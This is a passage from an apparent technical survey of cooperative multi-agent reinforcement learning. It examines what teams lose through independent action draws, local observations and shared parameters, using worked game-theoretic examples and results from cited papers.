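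The main experiment also doesn't separate the effect of correlated randomness from the effect of sharing observations. Six agents each receive a private number, and the two with the highest numbers must act. The proposed method succeeds 95.7% of the time, compared with 23% to 45% for the other methods. But its agents process one another's encoded observations before acting. An agent that knows all six numbers can tell whether its own is among the top two, so it needs no correlated randomness.

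The meal example is consistent with the general argument, even though its stipulated optimum is random, because the diner cares how often each meal appears over time. A reward that simply adds up over meals cannot make a mixture strictly better than its best component. If both controllers remember past meals, they can satisfy the diner without randomising, by serving vodka with pickles every tenth day and milk with cereal on the other days.

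### An opponent who can predict the team

A fixed schedule fails when an adversary can exploit it. Jain and colleagues describe a team of two that plays rock-paper-scissors against an adversary. If the teammates choose different actions, they lose. If they choose the same action, the usual rules apply, and they receive 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The teammates communicate in the open, so the adversary knows their joint policy before choosing, but not which action they will draw from it.

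The best joint policy plays rock-rock, paper-paper and scissors-scissors with probability ⅓ each, and earns 0 on average whatever the adversary does. A product cannot play these three pairs without also producing mismatches. By an exhaustive symbolic search, Jain and colleagues found that the best the teammates can do with separate draws is to use the same probabilities: rock with probability 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, scissors with probability √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, and paper never. The expected reward is then 5 − 4√2 ≈ −0.657. The expected rewards of four policies against each of the adversary's choices explain why:

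| Adversary plays | Correlated, ⅓ each | Always rock | Separate draws, ⅓ each | Best separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0 | −0.667 | −0.657 |
| **Paper** | 0 | −1 | −0.667 | −0.657 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | −0.667 | −0.142 |

A team that always plays rock never miscoordinates, but the adversary answers with paper every time. If the teammates independently choose each move with equal probability, the adversary gains nothing from knowing their policy, but they mismatch two thirds of the time. The best compromise is to never play paper, which makes them somewhat easier to exploit but lets them match a little more than half the time. This is only slightly better than choosing all three moves equally often.

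The earlier argument for a deterministic optimum fails here because the adversary reacts to the policy itself. Against an opponent with fixed habits, the team's reward is a weighted average, so some single pair of actions is best. Against this adversary, the team earns the lowest of the three averages in its column. Mixing can raise the lowest of several averages, even though it cannot raise any one of them above its best component. Two patrol robots face a similar problem if a burglar has watched their routine. They need to be unpredictable to the burglar but predictable to each other, and separate random draws cannot provide both. A common source of random numbers can, and Jain and colleagues build their method on one.

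### Several solutions in one policy

Some designers want a team to keep several good solutions available, even when a single one would earn as much reward. Fu and colleagues mention that this can help with exploration, adapting to new situations and working with people. For example, robots that know both ways of passing can work more easily with a person who habitually steps to the left.

Fu and colleagues measure the variety of a policy by its entropy. In the permutation game, they compare optimal factorised policies with optimal *auto-regressive* policies, in which the agents choose in sequence and each sees the choices made before its own. They prove that optimal factorised policies have entropy 0, while an optimal auto-regressive policy can have entropy log n!, the largest possible for a policy that always wins. It reaches this maximum when each agent picks uniformly among the numbers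 that are still free.

The published proof gives only one example of an optimal factorised policy, but every such policy must be deterministic. If two agents both gave positive probability to the same number, they would sometimes both draw it, and the policy would not be optimal. The agents' sets of possible numbers must therefore not overlap. There are only n numbers for the n agents, and each agent needs at least one, so each uses exactly one.

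Agents that choose independently gain very little variety in how they succeed by giving up a little reward. Suppose two XOR players have settled on (0, 1), and each independently switches its action 5% of the time. Their joint policy has an entropy of 0.57 bits, but they win only 90.5% of the time and reach the other solution, (1, 0), in only 0.25% of games. Nearly all the added variety consists of failures. If both players could see the same coin flip, they could use it to choose between the two solutions, which would give their joint policy a full bit of entropy and let them win every game.

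Fu and colleagues' experiments with four agents matched the theorem's prediction. Agents with separate policies always converged to one of the 24 winning joint actions, with zero entropy, while the auto-regressive policy covered all of them. The second test, *Bridge*, is a version of the XOR game that unfolds over time. Two agents must swap places across a bridge that only one can use at a time, so one has to step aside. Separate policies still earned the best possible reward, −0.48, but the same agent went first every time. When both agents stood at the ends of the bridge, the entropy of their choice was 0.01, compared with 0.74 for the auto-regressive policy.

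The solution a factorised team settles on can depend heavily on how its networks were initialised, according to *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022). A designer could therefore collect several solutions by training several teams, but this would take several times as much training. A single team can also vary its behaviour by rule, for example by letting robot 1 go first on even days and robot 2 on odd days. This gives two solutions without randomness, as long as the robots agree on the date and a predictable pattern does no harm.

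### Demonstrations that contain several solutions

In imitation learning, agents learn from recorded examples of good behaviour instead of from a reward. The usual training objective maximises the probability of each agent's recorded actions. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' behaviour, so when agents choose their actions independently, the total correlation between the demonstrators' actions adds directly to that divergence.

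Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Master-Mind* with robots that must reach their goals on a grid without colliding. Two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor one cell wide and have to swap places, with a single side cell where one can step aside. The training data consist of two expert solutions, one in which the first robot yields and one in which the second does. The solutions share exactly one state, in which either robot could go while the other waits. In that state, each robot's recorded action is "go" half the time and "wait" half the time, and the total correlation is 1 bit, as in the XOR game.

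The researchers trained three existing imitation methods on these recordings, five times each, and drew 1,000 joint actions from each trained policy at the shared state. All three methods let the robots exchange messages, but each robot then draws its final action separately. Each of the four combinations of actions came up between 22% and 28% of the time, so about half the joint actions were invalid, either because both robots waited or because both moved into each other. The researchers' own method, in which the messages include each robot's provisional random choice, produced a valid pair 94.8% of the time. Further training would not have helped the three older methods, because they had already learned each robot's action frequencies almost perfectly.

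How much such a failure matters depends on whether the robots can try again. If they stay where they are and draw again, the chance that they are still stuck after five draws is 1 in 32, but a collision may prevent a second draw.

Each agent can take its most frequent recorded action instead of drawing one at random. This works when there are two solutions and one is more common, but it can fail with three. Suppose two robots choose among three charging bays, and the demonstrators sent them to bays (1, 2) in 40% of cases, (2, 1) in 30% and (3, 1) in 30%. Bay 1 is the most frequent choice for both robot 1 (40%) and robot 2 (60%), so both drive to bay 1, which never happens in the demonstrations.

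More flexible individual policies do not solve the problem either. *MIMIC-D* (2025) deals with demonstrations that contain two or more expert actions for the same observation. It gives each agent a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through many small corrections and can keep all of the agent's options. But each agent runs its model on its own observation, so unless the agents share their noise, they may at first pick options that don't match. They can still adjust once they see how the others have begun to move.

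Another approach first learns a joint policy and then fits separate policies to it. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) describes this as a middle way between a joint policy, which needs everyone's observations when it runs, and a factorised policy learned directly from the data, which discards the coordination. How much coordination the separate policies keep depends on how the fit measures closeness. In the paper's version, each agent's policy receives its own share of the random noise and minimises the squared distance to the joint policy's output. Suppose the two winning pairs of actions are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the joint policy uses agent 1's noise to choose between them. Agent 2 cannot see that noise, so its best fit is the average of −1 and +1, 0, which is in neither pair.

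Huang and colleagues measured the same loss in machine translation. If a sentence has two good translations, a model that chooses each word independently may combine the first half of one with the second half of the other. They estimated the total correlation in four datasets and compared independent models with ones that choose words in sequence. On an English–German dataset with an estimated total correlation of 2.5 bits, the independent model scored 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and the sequential model scored 27.1. On a synthetic dataset with 0.9 bits, the gap was only 0.35 points. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish an exact relationship, and score gaps on different datasets are not strictly comparable.

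Huang and colleagues also found that a model can translate better while fitting the data worse. They continued training the same partly trained model once with each of two objectives, and plain imitation gave the higher likelihood but the lower BLEU score. The other objective used, among other things, simplified training data, in which a sequential model's translations replaced the varied human ones. A team's designers could do something similar by keeping only the recordings in which the same robot yields. The total correlation at the shared state then falls to zero, and the robots reproduce the remaining solution exactly while choosing separately.

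### Dependence and missing information

So far every agent has known everything the others know. Vyaltsev and colleagues drop this assumption and split the unavoidable loss of imitation into two parts. Let A be the experts' joint action, X everything the agents know between them at the moment of choice, Xᵢ what agent i knows, and X₋ᵢ what the others know. The smallest KL divergence that separate policies can reach, averaged over situations, is

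TC(A | X) + Σᵢ I(Aᵢ ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ)

The first term is the total correlation that remains among the experts' actions after conditioning on all the information. The second is a sum of conditional mutual informations, each of which measures how many bits of uncertainty about agent i's expert action the others' knowledge would remove, given what agent i already knows.

The derivation follows the earlier one. The average divergence equals −H(A | X) plus, for each agent, the average of −log qᵢ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ). An agent minimises its term by matching the experts' frequencies given its own information, which brings the term down to H(Aᵢ | Xᵢ). That entropy equals H(Aᵢ | X), the uncertainty that would remain with full information, plus the mutual information. Summing H(Aᵢ | X) over the agents and subtracting H(A | X) gives the total correlation, and the sum of the mutual informations is the second term. An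 imperfectly trained policy adds a third term for its own error, which more data and a larger network can reduce, but they cannot reduce the first two. If all agents know the same things, the second term is zero, and the formula becomes the one that Huang and colleagues proved for translation.

Two sets of recordings that look alike can differ in which term is positive. In both sets, two robots go to charging bays (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. In the first, the experts flipped a coin before each recording. The robots observe nothing that reveals the result, so the total correlation is 1 bit and the second term is zero. In the second, the experts followed a light that only robot 1 can see. The light determined their actions, so the total correlation is zero. Seeing the light would remove robot 2's 1 bit of uncertainty about which bay to take, so the second term is 1 bit.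 The loss is the same in both cases, and the best imitators reach a valid pair half the time.

Robot 1 can solve the second problem completely by telling robot 2 about the light. In the first problem, sharing observations does not help, as the corridor experiment showed, because robot 2 needs to know robot 1's random choice.

The split describes how faithfully a team can copy its teachers, but a team can copy them less faithfully without losing any reward. If both assignments of bays are equally good, both teams can ignore the coin and the light, always play (0, 1), and succeed every time. But if the light shows which assignment will charge the robots, no fixed convention succeeds every time, and robot 2 has to guess.

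## What agents lose by seeing only local observations

A robot has to guess the state of a light that only its partner can see, and giving it a separate network or a common source of random numbers does not help. A one-step game with two random bits isolates this problem.

### Two private bits

The environment draws two independent bits, x and y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees only x, and agent 2 sees only y. Both agents output a bit at the same time, and the team earns 1 if both outputs equal x XOR y, which is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. Otherwise it earns 0. A central controller that reads both x and y can send the answer to both agents and earn 1 every time.

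No decentralised policy earns more than ½ on average. Agent 1's output depends on x and perhaps on some random numbers, none of which carry information about y. Given x and these numbers, y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so x XOR y is too. Agent 1 is therefore right with probability ½, whatever rule it follows. The team earns its reward only when both agents are right, which happens at most half the time.

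The team reaches this limit if both agents always output 0, since the bits match half the time. Each agent has four deterministic rules: always output 0, always output 1, repeat its bit, or flip its bit. Of the 16 pairs of rules, two earn ½ (both agents output the same constant) and two earn 0 (they output different constants). In the other twelve, at least one agent uses its bit and the team earns ¼, so the agents do better if they ignore their bits and agree on a guess.

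The proof does not depend on how the two policies are related, so it covers separate and shared networks alike. The loss comes entirely from missing information, which accounts for 2 bits of the imitation loss, while the total correlation is zero. This fits the general fact, noted by Amato, that a Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so agents with separate policies lose no reward by drawing their actions independently, even when their information is local. If the agents could send each other their bits, they would win every time.

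### Memory and signalling

An agent can recover some hidden information by remembering what it has observed. In the tiger problem, the agents can listen several times before they open a door. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the team loses 2 for each round of listening, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening a door ends the episode. The team earns 20 if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

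If both agents listen once and open the door opposite the sound, the team loses 14.2 on average. If they listen three times and each follows the majority of its own three sounds, each finds the safe door 94% of the time instead of 85%, and the team breaks even on average after the listening penalties. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation cannot follow the majority. Amato notes that such reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, though they do well in tasks where the history adds little.

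With two possible sounds, an agent can hear 2ᵗ different sequences in t rounds, so a policy soon cannot list them all. A recurrent network has to learn from the reward alone which details to keep, which Amato considers difficult when rewards are noisy and rare.

Memory does not help in the two-bit game, because agent 1 never receives any information about y. But an agent's actions can carry information if others can observe them. Suppose the game starts with an extra step in which each agent outputs a bit that earns no reward but is visible to the other agent. If each outputs its own private bit, both then know x and y, and they win every time. If signalling reduces the team's reward by c, it is worth doing as long as c is below ½. In a warehouse, a robot could signal to another which bay it will take by turning towards it early.

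Both agents can run the same signalling rule, but they have to learn it together. The observer can't infer anything from the sender's movements until they vary with the situation, and the sender gains nothing by varying them until the observer responds. In one task in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025), one part of the state was visible to only two agents. The baseline methods, which had recurrent networks, did poorly, apparently because the other agents failed to infer it from those two agents' movements.

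### The difficulty of finding the best policies

Computing the best local policies can be extremely hard even with a complete model of the task. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove that it is *NEXP-complete* to decide whether a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K over a finite horizon. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, possibly an exponentially long one, in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

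The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an n-by-n grid so that all neighbours are compatible. The environment picks two cells at random and reveals one cell's coordinates to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell, and the team loses 1 if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for instance if both agents received the same cell but named different tiles. Neither agent knows the other's cell, so the team is certain to avoid a loss only if both agents answer from one complete valid tiling. Revealing the coordinates in a 1,024-by-1,024 grid takes 40 steps, but the tiling has more than a million cells. Since both agents answer from the same tiling, requiring them to share a policy would not make the problem easier.

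If every agent sees the full state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. A central controller that pools incomplete observations faces a harder problem, which known exact algorithms solve in exponential time. The decentralised problem is NEXP-complete, so it most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Suppose an agent has two possible observations and two actions. After five steps it can have received 32 different observation sequences, which gives it 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for choosing its next action. After ten steps it has 2¹⁰²⁴. For three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their observations together always reveal the state, so dividing the information among the agents is enough to make it hard.

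So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem exactly, and with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can. A practical training method therefore cannot guarantee the best team policy for every task, and the usual guarantee for policy gradients covers only a local optimum. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular warehouse may be much easier.

### When the critic knows more than the actor

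During training, a critic with the full state can score an action using information the actor lacks. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who serves coffee or tea without knowing which the customer prefers, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. A critic with access to the preference gives tea a value of 1 for one customer and −1 for the next. Both customers look the same to the barista, so one update makes tea more likely and the next makes it less likely. The updates correctly cancel on average, since tea has an expected value of 0 when the barista can't tell the customers apart, but they add noise that a critic with only the barista's information would avoid.

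Teammates' observations add noise in the same way. In Lyu and colleagues' *Guess Game*, two agents each see a random bit and try to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and otherwise earns 0. Every policy earns 0 on average. A critic that receives only one agent's bit and action always outputs 0, but one that receives both agents' bits and actions outputs 10, −10 or 0, and its output has a variance of 50.

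Lyu and colleagues prove that, once the critics are fully trained, a critic given all agents' histories produces the same expected gradient as one given only the agent's own history, with equal or higher variance. Adding the state to the histories also leaves the expected gradient unchanged. An actor therefore does not learn from the extra information to respond to facts it cannot observe. The information can still make the critic easier to train, and in their experiments the critic with both histories and state did best overall. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows for a single agent that the additional input can be any signal that depends on the state, not only the full state, without biasing the gradient.

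A critic that receives the state *instead of* the histories biases the gradient. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) attributes the bias to critics with all agents' histories, but by Lyu and colleagues' theorems those are unbiased. Lyu and colleagues calculate the size of the error in the tiger problem for two agents that each listen twice and then open the door their sounds favour, guessing if the sounds disagree. The two rounds of listening give a reward of −4 and opening the doors gives −12.175 on average, so the correct value at the start is −16.175. The state-only critic gives −18.175. The state is the same in both rounds of listening, and agents in it listen in two steps out of three, so the critic's estimate is the value for agents that listen three times on average. The error is much larger once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. They will then open the right-hand door and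 receive 19.93 on average, but the critic's estimate is still −18.175.

This error explains why a state-only critic gives agents no reason to listen. Listening does not move the tiger, so if the advantage is the one-step estimate r + V(s′) − V(s), without discounting, listening always scores −2, its immediate reward. Advantage estimates that rely more on actual later rewards reduce the bias. Training with a state-only critic may fail to reach even a local optimum, yet it did best in most of the StarCraft battles that Lyu and colleagues tested, where agents see most of what matters.

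Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, tried to reduce the mismatch. Their critic makes two estimates, one from the full state and one from only what the agent can currently observe. The actor learns from the local estimate unless the two disagree about whether an action did better than expected. In a search for targets with short-range sensors, TANDEM scored 3.70, against 2.63 for MAPPO with a full-state critic. With sensors that covered the whole arena, TANDEM scored 6.29 and MAPPO 5.99. The larger gain with short-range sensors fits the theory, but the researchers trained each method only once per task. TANDEM also beat MAPPO by 48.00 to 42.40 in a firefighting task where the two estimates used the same information, so some of its lead probably comes from the design of the critic network.

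### A task that local policies cannot solve well

In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) built a task in which the best behaviour depends on an observation that most of the team lacks. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. At every step, a hidden coin flip decides whether catching a prey gives a reward of 1 or −1, so an agent that catches prey without knowing the flip earns 0 on average. An indicator in a random corner shows the current flip, but agents can see it from only nine cells.

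The researchers trained four methods whose agents act on their own observations: independent Q-learning and three methods that train the agents' individual values through a joint one (VDN, QMIX and QTRAN). The best strategy for such agents is to find the indicator and herd the prey towards it, and none of the four methods earned a higher return than that strategy. In the researchers' own method, a coordination graph, the learned values for each pair of agents depend on both agents' histories, and the agents exchange messages before acting. One agent can then watch the indicator while others catch prey elsewhere, and the team came close to the best possible return.

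Agents can also fail when they have the information they need. In Böhmer and colleagues' other hunting task, two agents next to the same prey can see each other, but they must catch it together, and the team receives a penalty if one tries alone. With a penalty of 2, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX earned nothing, while the coordination graph learned a near-optimal policy. QTRAN, whose agents also act separately, learned the task too, though more slowly. The three unsuccessful methods failed in training because agents often make lone attempts while exploring, and they learn from the penalties to stop trying.

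### How much benchmarks depend on hidden information

Many standard benchmarks may not test the restriction to local observations much. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with ten runs each and no parameter sharing, and compared recurrent policies with policies that react only to the current observation. Memory significantly raised the return in 16 scenarios (43%): all three simple particle worlds, all twelve battles in a reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark, and one of five locomotion tasks. It made no significant difference in any of the 16 Overcooked kitchens or in Hanabi.

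The Hanabi result shows that the test depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. Players rely on hints about their own cards, so hidden information clearly matters. Tessera and colleagues attribute the result to IPPO and MAPPO using memory poorly. The lack of an advantage in other scenarios could also reflect weak learning, although it is unsurprising in the older Overcooked kitchens, where every agent sees everything.

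Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much a teammate's history helps to predict an agent's action, beyond what the agent's own history already predicts. The estimate exceeded their chance baseline in 26 of the 37 scenarios, which they take as a sign that teammates' private information matters. But each agent chooses its action using only its own history, so once that history is known, a teammate's history cannot improve the prediction and the exact value must be zero. The positive estimates probably reflect estimation error from limited data. The comparison of returns does not have this problem, but it measures only the value of an agent's own past. To measure what a team loses through local observation, researchers would have to compare the team with a controller that receives every agent's observations.

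## What agents lose by sharing parameters when they see the same thing

Suppose all ten warehouse robots run the same network and receive the full state. With separate policies, the team could settle on one good joint action. But robots that share a network and receive the same input get the same action probabilities, and the full state alone does not indicate which robot is receiving it. The robots can still act differently by chance, but they cannot arrange in advance that one goes while another waits.

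### One policy for both players of the XOR game

Let p be the probability that the shared policy chooses 1. The team wins if one agent draws 1 and the other draws 0, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = ½, where the team wins half the time, while separate policies can win every time. Fu and colleagues conclude that shared policy learning cannot find an optimal policy for the game. A better algorithm or a larger network would not help, because no value of p wins more than half the time.

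Agents that share a policy can benefit from randomness, which they didn't need when each had its own. Two agents that follow the same deterministic rule and see the same thing always match, so they never win. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) uses the same game, with a penalty of 1 for matching, to show that a team restricted to identical strategies can no longer rely on deterministic ones. Both deterministic strategies give a penalty of 1, while having each agent flip its own fair coin gives an expected penalty of 0.5.

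Sudhakara and Nayyar study identical strategies because designers may have to use them, and they do not claim that such strategies are always best. The public would expect a self-driving car company to run the same control algorithm in all its cars, and agents in a changing population may not know their own index or how many others there are.

### How the loss grows with the team

Kuba and colleagues extend the XOR game to show how much reward a team can lose by sharing parameters. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time.

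Under a shared policy, every agent chooses 0 with the same probability θ. Each of the two winning joint actions contains n/2 zeros and n/2 ones, so each has probability θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2). The expected reward is therefore

J(θ) = 2 · [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2)

The product θ(1 − θ) has a maximum of ¼, at θ = ½, so the best shared policy earns 2 · (¼)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ. The best separate policies earn 1, so 2/2ⁿ is also the ratio of the best shared return to the best separate return. This result is Proposition 1 of the paper, and *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats it as an example.

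This game is unusually demanding, because it matters which agents choose 0 as well as how many. In a warehouse, any robot can usually do any job. Three other tasks have this property, and separate policies win all of them every time:

- Exactly one agent must act. If each acts with probability p, the team wins with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The best choice is p = 1/n, which gives (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.
- Exactly half the agents must act. The team wins with probability C(n, n/2) · [p(1 − p)]^(n/2), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half the team. The best choice is p = ½, which gives C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ.
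- In the permutation game, all agents must choose different numbers. If the shared policy gives number k the probability pₖ, the team wins with probability n! · p₁p₂…pₙ. A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the best shared policy picks uniformly and wins with probability n!/nⁿ.

| Best shared policy's chance of winning | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
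| **Exactly one acts** | 0.500 | 0.422 | 0.387 | 0.370 |
| **Exactly half act** | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.246 | 0.080 |
| **Fixed halves (Proposition 1)** | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.0020 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| **Permutation game** | 0.500 | 0.094 | 0.00036 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

With two agents, all four tasks are the XOR game. In larger teams, they differ in how many agents must act. When exactly one must act and each acts with probability p = 1/n, the number of acting agents averages 1, and its standard deviation stays just below 1 as the team grows. The chance of exactly one agent acting therefore levels off at 1/e, about 0.368. When half must act and each acts with probability 1/2, the standard deviation is √n/2, which is 5 for a hundred agents. The probability spreads over more possible numbers as the team grows, so a team four times as large wins about half as often.

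In the permutation game, a separate condition must hold for every number. If the agents draw one after another, the first cannot clash with anyone, the second avoids the first agent's number with probability (n − 1)/n, and the last must draw the only free number, which has probability 1/n. Going from n to n + 1 agents multiplies the chance of winning by [n/(n + 1)]ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, so the chance falls exponentially. The chance of winning also falls exponentially with fixed halves, because each additional agent must draw the one value that fits. The best policy is a fair coin whether the halves are fixed or any half may act. With ten agents, every joint action then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but 252 of them win if any half may act and only 2 if the halves are fixed.

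All of these tasks give no reward for a near miss, and the exponential losses depend on that. On average, ten robots that pick charging bays at random fill all ten bays only once in 2,756 attempts, but they fill 6.5 bays per attempt. If the reward is the fraction of bays in use, sharing parameters loses about a third of it, and the average fraction filled stays above 63% for any team size with one bay per robot. If 50 of 100 agents should act and each flips a fair coin, the number that act differs from 50 by only about four on average.

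Kuba and colleagues also tested sharing in simulated locomotion, where several agents control the joints of one body. Their algorithm HATRPO gives each agent its own network and updates the networks one after another. Replacing these with one shared network led to worse policies than the separate networks, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two, though the shared version still outperformed MAPPO. The researchers see the gap as support for Proposition 1, but the support is indirect because the agents move different parts of the body and so probably need different behaviour even when their observations differ. Sharing also breaks the sequential update that the algorithm's guarantee of steady improvement depends on.

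### Ties that time or private information can break

In a one-step game, each agent draws only once, but over several steps a chance difference between two agents can become a lasting one. Suppose two agents play the XOR game many times and see each other's choices. Both follow the same rule, which is to flip a fair coin each round until their choices differ, and then keep repeating their own last choice. They lose the first round with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, and so on, so on average they lose less than one round however long they play. They can keep making different choices under the same policy because their histories differ after the first win.

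This probably explains why sharing parameters did less harm in *Bridge*, the version of the XOR game that unfolds over time. Fu and colleagues measured a reward of −0.64 for a shared policy there and −0.48 for separate policies. Agents that block each other on the bridge lose time, but they can try again.

Memory can also matter more under sharing. In Sudhakara and Nayyar's model, each agent has a private local state and both see a record of all earlier actions. If the agents may use different strategies, they can forget their past local states without loss. Forgetting may reduce performance when their strategies must be identical. Suppose each agent first sees a private random bit and outputs it, and then both play the XOR game. The record contains both outputs, but agents with identical strategies can't tell from the record alone which output is their own. An agent that remembers its bit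 can tell when the outputs differ, which happens half the time. If each agent repeats its bit in that case and flips a coin otherwise, they win 75% of games. Agents that have forgotten their bits win 50%.

Private information about the task can break ties too. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two robots that reach a resource only one of them can use. Each robot either claims it or holds back. If only one claims it, that robot gets it. If both hold back, one gets it at random, and if both claim it, they destroy it. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with a high need and 4 to one with a low need. Each robot is equally likely to have either need, and knows only its own.

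The best shared strategy is for each robot never to claim the resource when its need is low, and to claim it with probability 1/6 when its need is high. This gives the team 5.04 on average. (The paper prints 4.28 because it values the resource at 4 whenever both robots hold back. The true figure must be at least 5, since the robots earn 5 by never claiming the resource.) With separate strategies, robot 1 can claim the resource whenever its need is high while robot 2 always holds back, which gives 5.25. If both needs were public, the robots could earn 5.5. In this example, the team loses 0.21 by sharing a strategy, slightly less than the 0.25 it loses because the needs are private.

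### Why retraining one agent does not help

Emmons and colleagues prove that if a policy shared by a team of robots is a local optimum, giving one robot its own copy and training that copy further cannot raise the reward. A shared policy is a local optimum when no small change that all the robots make to it together raises the reward.

The theorem covers any game with a common reward in which the agents that share a strategy are interchangeable. A *symmetry* of a game is a reordering of the agents that leaves the expected rewards unchanged, and two agents are interchangeable if a symmetry puts one in the other's place. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. According to the theorem, every local optimum among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium. So if no small change to the shared strategy improves the reward, no single agent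 can improve it by changing its own strategy, however large the change.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one agent could raise the reward by Δ by switching to some action a. Let all n agents switch to a with a small probability ε each. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about nε, and the team then gains Δ on average. The chance that two or more switch is at most about n²ε²/2. The team may lose a lot when that happens, but for small enough ε the gain outweighs the loss, because ε² shrinks faster than ε. A small shared change would then raise the reward, so the starting point was not a local optimum.

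In the XOR game, for instance, two agents that each choose 1 with probability 0.3 win 42% of the time. If one of them always chose 1, they would win 70%. If both instead shifted a tenth of their probability to choosing 1, each would choose it with probability 0.37, and they would win 46.6%. The only shared strategy that cannot be improved this way is choosing 1 with probability 0.5.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another to work. The team earns 2 if it serves both groups and 1 if both taxis pick the same one. The best shared strategy is again for each taxi to flip a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi always picks the home group instead, the team still averages 1.5, because the other taxi picks the work group only half the time. The team can earn 2 every time only if both taxis change their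 strategies.

The converse of the theorem is false. If both groups are so large that each needs two taxis, the team earns 1 when the taxis make the same choice and 0 otherwise. It is again a Nash equilibrium for each taxi to flip a fair coin, but this is now the worst shared strategy. It earns ½ on average, while two taxis that both always drive home earn 1.

Vadori and colleagues' result on the pooled gradient also shows why the theorem holds. A shared update moves the policy in the direction that would help one randomly chosen agent if the others stayed fixed. Where that update is zero, an agent cannot gain by making a small change alone. The team's reward is linear in each agent's own action probabilities, so an agent cannot gain by making a large change alone either.

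If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. If the agents' rewards differ from the common one by at most ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating. But the theorem assumes that training reaches a local optimum among all random strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan for the task, and training a neural network may stop elsewhere. Emmons and colleagues also point out that the proof does not carry over directly to policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution, such as those that set a drone's motor power. The proof requires moving a little probability onto a single action, which a normal distribution cannot do.

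How much a team loses also depends on which agents share. Emmons and colleagues place four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink, with one group of guests at each corner. Guests can reach the butler at their own corner and the two next to it. A group is worth 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can't get any drink. If all four butlers share a strategy, their best one is to hold food with probability √2 − 1, about 0.41, which gives an expected value of 1.66 per group. If each pair of butlers at opposite corners shares a strategy instead, one pair can always hold food and the other drink, so every group is worth 2, the maximum.

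### Changes by several agents at once

The fair coins in the taxi game are a Nash equilibrium, so neither taxi can gain by changing its policy alone, but the two can gain by changing together. If one taxi drives home with probability ½ + ε and the other with probability ½ − ε, the expected reward rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2ε². After any such change, however small, each taxi can raise the expected reward again by moving its own probability further in the same direction.

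Emmons and colleagues prove that this is typical. In games they call non-degenerate, a local optimum among shared strategies is also a local optimum among separate strategies if and only if it is deterministic. Roughly, a game is non-degenerate if at most one agent has another action that is just as good for the team at any deterministic equilibrium, and if the team's payoff at any random equilibrium depends on which actions the agents draw.

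For a deterministic strategy, the proof expands the expected reward according to how many agents deviate. If each agent deviates with a small probability, single deviations are far more likely than joint ones. By non-degeneracy, at least one agent in any pair strictly loses by deviating alone, and for small probabilities that loss outweighs anything the pair could gain by deviating together.

For a random strategy, the proof takes the smallest group of agents whose combined choice affects the reward while the other agents still draw at random. Some combination of actions by this group must earn more than the average. Each member shifts a little probability towards its part of that combination. The average reward rises when the shift leads all the members to play their parts, and stays the same when it leads only some of them to do so. The separate strategies therefore beat the shared one,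 however small the shift. In the taxi game, the group is both taxis, and the combination is one going home and one going to work.

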